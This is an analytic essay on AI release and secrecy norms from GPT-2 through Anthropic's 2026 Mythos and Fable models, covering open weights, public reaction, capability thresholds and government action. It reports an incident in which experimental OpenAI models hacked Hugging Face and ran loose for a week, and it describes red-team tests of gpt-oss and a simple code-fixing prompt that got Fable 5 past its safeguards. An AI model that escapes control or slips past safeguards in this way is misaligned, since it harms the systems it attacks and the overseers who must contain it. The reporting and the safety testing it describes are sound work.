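DeepMind has lost many people since it tightened its publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the stricter rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

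Where the departing staff went, however, is evidence against Bostrom's mechanism. Over the previous twelve months, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who mainly wanted to publish would be unlikely to have chosen Anthropic, which generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, or OpenAI, which set the example of secrecy with GPT-4. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, shares in companies that had yet to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products.

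Secrecy seems to hurt recruitment most when other laboratories still publish openly. Once all the best-equipped laboratories are secretive, a researcher who insists on publishing has to give up access to the largest models, which may matter more to a career than another paper. Companies can also give researchers recognition without publishing their methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 report omits the training method but lists what each contributor worked on, so its staff could show future employers that they had helped build the model. Researchers do like to publish, as Bostrom said, but not enough to keep laboratories open about their work once a rival could offer millions of dollars and a place on a famous project.

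### Giving the weights away

Other companies moved further from withholding by publishing their models' weights. Meta gave OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022 and let anyone download most of the smaller versions. It also published the team's log of crashes and repairs during training, which most developers would keep private.

Meta did not become more careful after LLaMA leaked in 2023. Four months later, it released Llama 2 under a licence that required special permission only for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users. This restricted Meta's largest competitors but almost nobody else.

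DeepSeek also reduced some of the secrecy about methods. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users and kept its training method private. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. It had mainly given R1 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. R1 learned to write out long chains of reasoning because these led to more rewards. Other developers could now copy the approach without guessing.

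Eleven days after the release, Altman wrote in a public question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He wanted a new open-source strategy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead* adds that not everyone at the company agreed, that the new strategy was not yet a priority, and that he expected OpenAI's lead to shrink.

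In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language model with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Because anyone could retrain the model, the company tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

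The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tasks, but was not a large advance over what people could already download. OpenAI counted these results among its reasons for publishing.

This was a much better test than anything OpenAI did before releasing GPT-2, because it measured what a determined misuser could achieve instead of looking for misuse on internet forums. But the comparison with other open-weight models has the same weakness as Anthropic's reason for launching Claude. If every developer may publish a model 5% more dangerous than the best one available, ten such releases make the public's best model 63% more dangerous, even though no single company has done anything alarming. OpenAI's comparison with its "High" level guards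 against this, because that level stays fixed when competitors publish models.

### The arguments over open weights

Bostrom explained in 2017 that a company might profit from giving its discoveries away if it owns something that becomes more valuable when many people use them. A software firm, for example, may give away a program and sell advice on how to use it. Several supporters of open-weight models are in this position. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and people who download a model need one or the other. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free Llama took little away from its own sales and put pressure on companies whose income came from selling access to their models.

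In the summer of 2026 all four signed an open letter in support of open-weight AI, along with OpenAI, Intel, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and more than a hundred others. Alexander discussed it on Astral Codex Ten and thought the best argument for open weights was that only a downloaded model can belong to its user, because a company can restrict or withdraw a hosted one. If the economy comes to depend on AI, he wrote, this could be the difference between "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Supporters also argue that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", since criminals will get hold of open-weight models anyway and everyone else can use them for defence.

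The second argument is weaker than the first. Defenders can already use hosted models that are better at security work than anything they could download, so open weights mainly help people the hosts refuse to serve, including criminals and honest researchers whose questions set off a filter.

Anthropic did not sign. It made a statement in favour of open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

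Alexander was neutral on open weights, and he thought most AI safety organisations were too. He did not expect open weights to last, but he thought the public would reject precautions until something went wrong and would then demand strong ones. He expected criminals using AI to cause billions of dollars of damage, and governments to step in long before the internet collapsed. Biological attacks frightened him more. He expected AI to make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably serve as a warning. He admitted that a small attack might not come first, because such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. He preferred to save political influence for the danger of a superintelligence, which would avoid giving any warning.

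His plan relies on governments being able to act in time after the first disaster. A ban could stop companies from publishing new weights, but anyone who had already downloaded the old ones would still have them, including the criminals if the model that caused the disaster was open.

National rivalry has made restraint harder still. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that until DeepSeek joined them, only three to five companies, all American, could build the most advanced models. A few companies in one country might have agreed on when to withhold a model, but including competitors under a rival government is much harder. The number of developers who would have to agree also keeps growing. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $63 million in two years,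 which many more companies and governments could afford.

The same rivalry has made open weights harder to defend in the United States. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that open weights seem foreign and almost unpatriotic because China produces the best open-weight models. Parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because of their hard line on China, but had not explicitly asked for a full ban.

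## How researchers, the press and the public reacted

OpenAI hoped that withholding GPT-2 would start a careful discussion about when to release AI models. People began arguing the same day, but at first mostly about OpenAI's conduct and the headlines. Expectation 6 was that an early warning would start a serious public debate. Whether it was met depends on what that argument led to and on how people responded to later warnings about much stronger systems.

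### How "too dangerous to release" spread

OpenAI told selected journalists about GPT-2 before it told the public. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* explains that the company emailed them under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so many stories appeared at once on 14 February 2019. A few journalists also got to use the full model.

The email covered both a new model and the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI later explained that it was worried about text generators as a class, and had withheld this one because it could not be sure the model was harmless. Headline writers left out that distinction. Wired called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public", as a link in ACM SIGAI's *OpenAI* (2019) shows, and another outlet told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

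In its announcement, OpenAI wrote of "concerns about malicious applications" and said it was unsure of its decision. The words "too dangerous" do not appear there, but in 2026 The Decoder still quoted "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own declaration. Readers who know only that phrase will mistake OpenAI's hesitant prediction for a confident one that failed.

### What the critics objected to

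Howard reported that academics who worked on language mostly reacted badly, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because the ordinary people he had spoken to were stunned by the model, and because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step in developing a technology.

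The complaint about publicity was harder to dismiss. Lowe explained the reasoning in *OpenAI's GPT-2*: journalists write more about dangerous AI, and a nonprofit that gets more coverage probably gets more donations. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, believed the staff were sincere but admitted that outsiders had to take this on trust. Some critics also accepted that the danger was real. One researcher, in an essay reproduced by Zeus News, accused OpenAI of probably orchestrating the coverage but saw risks in such programs, having trained one in 2015 to fake product reviews in a particular reviewer's style.

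Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. His comparison left out scale, which was OpenAI's concern.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the most detailed criticism, which was about open science. Google had published its language model BERT less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and EFF thought that researchers' expectation of openness counteracted those reasons. If a respected laboratory broke with that expectation, others might publish less too, and research could turn into "an arms race between corporate giants".

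EFF was right that companies would publish less, and from 2023 they did. The main reason was competition, and there is little sign that OpenAI's decision caused the change.

EFF also wanted academics to have the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen it but no researchers he knew of had. His criticism was fair, because journalists are unlikely to measure how well a model writes propaganda. OpenAI began sharing the larger versions with research partners three months later.

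OpenAI thanked eleven people in its post for comments on drafts, including the law professor Ryan Calo, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the language researcher Sam Bowman, so the charge that it consulted nobody is only partly true. But commenting did not give them a vote on the decision, and EFF wanted independent researchers to agree on a process before any laboratory withheld a model again.

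EFF and Howard also disagreed about OpenAI's comparison with computer security. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. EFF objected that no manufacturer could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. Howard thought the comparison held in one respect, since a few months' warning would let people prepare. The detector OpenAI published in November was too inaccurate to use alone, which suggests that EFF's view of what a delay could achieve was more accurate.

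Howard set out a case for releasing GPT-2, but he did not oppose the decision to withhold it and ended by writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily afford and a small organisation could not, so withholding it might weaken those defending against misuse. He thought publishing would bring malicious use sooner, but withholding would leave people with fewer defences.

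### The case for OpenAI's decision

Hugh Zhang argued for release by comparing GPT-2 to Photoshop. According to Dynamically Typed's *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?*, he thought faked photographs do little damage now because everyone knows how easy they are to make, and that they were more dangerous when only people like Stalin could make them.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that writing differs from pictures because it is the main way people communicate, while pictures usually just support the text. He was most worried about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Someone had flooded the Federal Communications Commission with comments against net neutrality, and was caught because nearly all the comments followed the same pattern. GPT-2 could write thousands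 of comments without such a pattern.

Zelikman also described the drawbacks of several ways to adapt. If websites checked every user's identity, people would lose their anonymity. If people listened only to those they already trusted, echo chambers would get worse. Longer posts were harder to fake, but few people want to write an essay every time they comment, and better models would soon be able to fake those too.

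He expected someone to copy GPT-2 within months, so his case did not depend on keeping it secret. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he argued that researchers should practise on a fairly harmless model before they had to decide about a dangerous one, and that refusing to publish would get lawmakers' attention. This argument concedes part of the critics' charge because it counts publicity as a benefit. A warning designed to attract attention may work once, but if no harm follows, people may trust the next one less.

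Lowe took a similar view of the practice run. The sarcasm of famous researchers disappointed him because he thought students would copy their attitude without thinking about the issue. He wrote that the field needed "a venue that is not Twitter", and he wanted a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for papers.

### What the argument led to in 2019

The Next Web thought OpenAI had failed to start the debate it wanted, because researchers argued about exaggerated news coverage instead. That was reasonable in the first weeks, but a more useful discussion followed. OpenAI reported that by the summer the AI company Hugging Face had built a chatbot on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of releasing it and decided not to publish the large version. DeepMind had also written about publication norms for such models.

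In June, Clark testified to Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text. He said that people still had limited control over what language models wrote, and correctly predicted that research across the field would improve that control.

Expectation 6 therefore partly came true among specialists, who discussed release decisions more than before. The Partnership on AI later drew up its recommendations. Any lasting effect on the public is hard to find, and most people had probably forgotten GPT-2 by the time ChatGPT appeared.

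### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, had given a reason to expect that warnings would achieve little. He cited psychology experiments in which smoke drifts into a room. A student who is alone responds 75% of the time, but students are much less likely to respond when the people around them seem unconcerned. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish.

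A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody loses face by leaving. The alarm isn't strong evidence of a fire. He pointed out, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, that smoke under a door is better evidence. He thought no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. People would have to act while others still thought it was silly, or else, in a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reproduces, "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

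Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, believed instead that certain achievements would serve as canaries in a coal mine, warning of AGI early enough for people to respond. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that this works only if there is ample time between the canaries' collapse and AGI.

People would also have to agree on which achievements count as canaries. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, art and the Turing test as achievements that somebody once thought would show AGI was close. AI has managed all of them, without general agreement on what any of them meant. The page also lists a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the American olympiad, but the public discussion was about its hacking ability.

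### Opinion polls before and after ChatGPT

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results.

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Adults under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% |
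| 2022 | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% |

The only large change among adults as a whole was a rise between 2022 and 2023, when millions of people started using ChatGPT. GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI training came out in the same period, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT. DeepSeek's R1 and Mythos Preview, which came later, made no visible difference. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a sampling error of at least 1.7 points either way, so the small movements since 2023 may be due to chance.

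Pew did not ask about AGI, and much of the worry is about work. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew's series starts two years after the GPT-2 announcement, so it cannot show whether the announcement changed public opinion.

Polls from autumn 2026 come closer to Yudkowsky's subject. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of 2,140 Americans surveyed in late September held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans feared AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

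These results show that it is no longer embarrassing to worry about losing control of AI, which is part of what Yudkowsky thought an alarm would have to achieve. Neither poll has an earlier result for comparison, so we can't tell from them which event was responsible.

### The pause letter and the Hugging Face incident

In March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

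A more alarming event came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects the reactions. Reuters reported that the AI was loose for almost a week before anyone caught it. In an update quoted there, OpenAI said one of the models was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. Altman said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He also said OpenAI had paused training, but did not make clear whether he meant one model or all of them.

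*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as an example of a warning shot, so this incident would count as one. A warning shot shows that a danger is real, while a fire alarm would make people agree that AGI is near. The incident did not even produce agreement about the danger. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm it had done. Alexander replied that the first symptom of cancer may also be a mild cough. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a lesson about open weights, because closed models had refused to help his company investigate the attack and a Chinese open-weight model had complied. People interpreted the incident according to their existing beliefs or commercial interests.

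### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter that served partly as an alarm. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that day and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Dario Amodei and Sutskever, who both signed, had also been among the seven authors of the GPT-2 post. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not signed at first, though OpenAI endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*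 (2026) adds that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

The signers asked for much less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted the means to slow down, but did not yet call for a slowdown. They were also much closer to AI development. Alexander quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought the letter's main purpose was to create common knowledge. Each company might be willing to stop if the others did, and the letter let them all see that. Alexander added that employees now knew their bosses accepted support for a slowdown. This is very close to Yudkowsky's account of what a fire alarm does.

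The Hugging Face incident probably helped, but the letter's stated reason was the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the opening lines, which refer to this belief, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers were mostly responding to what they saw at work.

Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the matter, but he gave less attention to the possibility that insiders would create the common knowledge themselves, without waiting for an event. It is unclear whether they did so in time. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter too little, too late. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Donald Trump has opposed slowing down for fear of giving China an advantage.

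### The November lawsuit

Four nonprofits filed a lawsuit based on the companies' warnings in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

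Advocacy groups have sued major AI companies, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups rely on a California law against unfair competition and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves among the practices the groups call unlawful. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

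The complaint cites the executives' statements about catastrophe as evidence against their companies. If this works, a developer in the position OpenAI was in in 2019 will have a reason not to describe publicly what its model might do, because future plaintiffs could use the description against it. Its lawyers may advise it to say less.

### How people received Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, commentators immediately thought of GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, pointed out that three of Anthropic's founders had helped write the GPT-2 post, and accused them of using a method he called "scare, hype, release". His evidence was that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning, and that two months later the company sold a version of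 the model to anyone who would pay.

Marcus is right that the warning was good for business. But the sequence he describes could be either a marketing trick or honest caution, because a developer that wants time to prepare would also give a warning, wait and then release the model. The public version had safeguards that the restricted one lacked, and Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models widely once those safeguards were ready. Marcus mentions the safeguards but gives no reason to think they were only for show.

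Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create excitement. But he wrote in a comment quoted by The Decoder that "in this case I expect their caution is warranted". Anthropic could point to specific flaws that its model had found in widely used software, while OpenAI had listed things that might go wrong. Some people outside Anthropic had also noticed a change, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that AI-written security reports had suddenly stopped being rubbish about a month before he spoke.

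Specialists received Mythos Preview better than GPT-2, largely because they did not have to take the developer's word for the danger. In 2019, outsiders could neither test GPT-2 nor check OpenAI's fears against their own work.

### Whether GPT-2 cost later warnings their credibility

In 2019 The Next Web predicted that false stories about GPT-2 would damage research, the media's credibility and politicians' understanding of AI. If that prediction was right, OpenAI's caution about a weak model may have made people less willing to listen to warnings about a dangerous one later.

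People such as Marcus cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and The Decoder recalls that the industry "rolled its eyes". These references do not show that GPT-2 caused distrust of AI companies, because someone who already distrusts them will naturally mention it as an example. Better evidence would be an experiment in which some people read about GPT-2 before they hear a new warning, or a record of an official who ignored a warning because of GPT-2, but neither seems to exist.

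A single false alarm should not reduce trust very much. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or to be seeking publicity, and that 60% of an honest company's early warnings turn out to be false alarms, compared with 90% of a publicity seeker's. After one false alarm, the probability that the company is honest falls from 50% to 40%.

The reaction in 2026 also counts against the hypothesis that people learned from GPT-2 to ignore warnings about new models. Marcus himself complains that the world panicked over Mythos, that Anthropic held hushed meetings in Washington and that "so many folks ate it all up".

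People can also distrust a company's motives and still believe the danger is real. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* criticised AI companies for warning about cyberattacks while fighting safety rules. The group then helped bring the November lawsuit, which treats the companies' warnings as true.

GPT-2 seems to have made the developers who gave the warning doubt their own caution. There is less evidence that it made the public doubt them. By 2024 Clark was using GPT-2 as an example of safety experts misjudging the timing of a danger, and he had become more sceptical of strict regulation. In 2025 OpenAI cited its own "outsized caution" over GPT-2 when it defended releasing models early. Both had other reasons for these positions, including commercial ones, so they may have used the episode mainly as a convenient argument.

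## The return of withholding, from capability thresholds to Claude Mythos

In the three years after ChatGPT's launch, leading developers rarely kept a finished model from the public for safety reasons. They released their models with safeguards, and several companies promised to apply specific safeguards if a model became dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic returned to withholding with Claude Mythos Preview, because it did not yet have safeguards it trusted for the model.

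### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold needs a dangerous ability, a test for it, and a set of safeguards that the developer must have ready once a model passes the test. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic (2026) describes its promises as "if-then" commitments. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter protection against misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, and Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what models at those levels could do.

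*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. This promise is easier to make before a company has a finished model that customers want to buy. Thresholds also address a weakness in the GPT-2 release, when OpenAI listed the factors it was weighing but never said what result would make it stop.

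OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It later revised the framework to use two capability levels, as described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

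OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, so machine-written propaganda, one of the main reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-2, no longer has a threshold. OpenAI now deals with persuasion by prohibiting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

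### Claude Opus 4 and the limits of thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The company was not certain that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the ASL-3 safeguards were ready and a further assessment had shown that the model did not need stricter ones. Anthropic added classifiers that blocked dangerous questions and answers.

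In practice, thresholds mostly determined what a developer had to add before a release, and seldom whether the release went ahead. OpenAI took the same approach a month later, when its models came close to the High level in biology. It expanded its testing, strengthened its safeguards and continued releasing models.

The companies also write the rules they have to follow, and a standard is a weak constraint if a company can relax it in the month it has to meet it. In the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026), its published history of the policy, calls this a minor revision. Anthropic also discloses there some small lapses in the policy's first year, such as finishing some tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for getting a model to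 do its best. It deserves credit for disclosing them.

By February 2026 Anthropic had found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

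Some of the safeguards were also more than any one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and published safety goals that it described as nonbinding. In April it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit. This is weaker than the 2023 version's promise to pause, as GovAI describes it. Anthropic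 has updated the policy several times since, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after it rewrote the policy. It did not release the model to the public because the model could be used to attack software. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a hacker could misuse, and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws.

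The Decoder describes examples of both. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic also tested models on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

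Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find that software's weaknesses. The dangerous ability is therefore hard to remove without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners included the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Apple, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security and networking companies. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also had access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It hoped the partners could fix the most serious flaws in their software before other developers had similar models.

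Unlike OpenAI in February 2019, Anthropic said from the beginning what would end the restriction. It planned to develop new safeguards, try them first on a less dangerous Opus model, and then release models like Mythos widely.

Capability thresholds seem to have played little part in the decision. Anthropic's history of its policy discusses thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but mentions none for hacking. The company appears to have judged the case on its merits, much as OpenAI had with GPT-2, though with far better evidence.

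### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had said. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. The model completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

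The most thorough outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so the trend would have reached its level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

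Some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced this partly to a mix-up between versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a stronger one. Several benchmarks were also too easy, and two models that score near the maximum look alike even if one is much better.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In a test on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring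 data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

These results weaken Anthropic's argument about how much Mythos Preview helps defenders, but strengthen its argument for keeping the model from the public. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, so if older models were already good at finding them, the partners gained less from Mythos Preview than the long list of discoveries suggests. The model had clearly improved most at writing exploits, which attackers need. But exploits also help defenders, because a working one shows a program's maintainers that the flaw is real and should be fixed first.

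### Fable 5 and the week before it

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems. Checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the main difficulty, rather than finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards.

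In the same post, Anthropic said that general release would require safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Anthropic did not explain in either announcement what changed in those seven days. It had been working on the safeguards for months and may have finished testing them that week. The sequence is still awkward, because Anthropic decides for itself when its models are safe.

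Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check for attempts to distil the model. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. On average, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

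Most of these interventions must be false alarms. If 4% of a million sessions trigger the classifiers and 400 of those involve an attacker, 39,600 of the 40,000 interventions are mistaken. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had the same problem, but false alarms on Fable 5 do less damage because the user still gets an answer from a good model. A classifier can therefore be useful for controlling access even when it is too inaccurate for policing the internet.

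The biology safeguards were especially broad. Anthropic had asked the model to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model beat specialised programs, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus, so the company blocked most questions about biology until it could separate the harmful ones more precisely.

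Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses all its safeguards. They did not find one, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said in the announcement that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

### The government steps in

Three days later, the American government acted on a much narrower jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, one of the launch partners, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

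On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A US official confirmed this in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

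The company complied but disagreed. It said the letter gave no details of the danger, and that the same standard, if applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later repeated the test with other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards without reaching any of the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict.

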